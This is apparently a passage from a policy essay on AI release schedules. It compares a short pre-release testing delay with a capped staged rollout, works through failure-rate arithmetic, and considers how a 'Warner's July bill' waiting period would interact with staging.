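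The first users may also differ from later ones. If the situation that causes a failure is ten times rarer among the first users, the 1% stage takes 50 days to reveal a failure instead of five. Choosing the first users at random avoids much of this problem, but developers worried about misuse usually start with partners they trust, who are unlikely to resemble the public. A developer could give dangerous features to trusted partners and everything else to a random sample, although it would then have to monitor the two groups separately.

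Even a random sample of users can't reproduce accidents that depend on many people using the system at once. If an accident happens only when agents belonging to two users meet, and users meet at random, then releasing the system to 1% of users produces 0.01% as many of those meetings as a full release. A developer could test such meetings deliberately, but only if somebody had thought of them.

### Staging after a short delay

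A short delay and a staged release can help find different faults. During the delay, testers can look for harms that would be intolerable or irreversible, and developers can fix the common faults. Releasing the system to a first group of users can then reveal rarer faults that appear only in ordinary use.

In the earlier system with a few common faults and many rare ones, two weeks of testing removed 85% of the accidents, and the next 16 days removed another 1.5%. Suppose that system initially fails twice per million uses, and its developer tests it for 14 days, then allows 10% of full use for the remaining 16 days instead of continuing to test. In those 16 days, people would use the system 160 million times, 200 times the number of conversations the testers would have held. It would fail about 48 times, and people would notice about five of those failures.

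A 30-day delay with no first stage would prevent those 48 failures during the wait. But after day 30 the system would cause about 27 failures a day at full use, so it would reach 48 in less than two days. Staging lets the developer learn from the early failures before use grows tenfold, and it gives the public 160 million more uses in the first month.

Warner's July bill probably wouldn't allow this schedule, because even a preview for paying customers would have to wait the full 21 days. Lawmakers could instead require 14 days without outside use, followed by a period of capped use. They would have to decide who can extend the capped period after a failure. Each extra day at 10% would mean 90 million fewer uses, so the developer would have a strong reason to call the failure minor.
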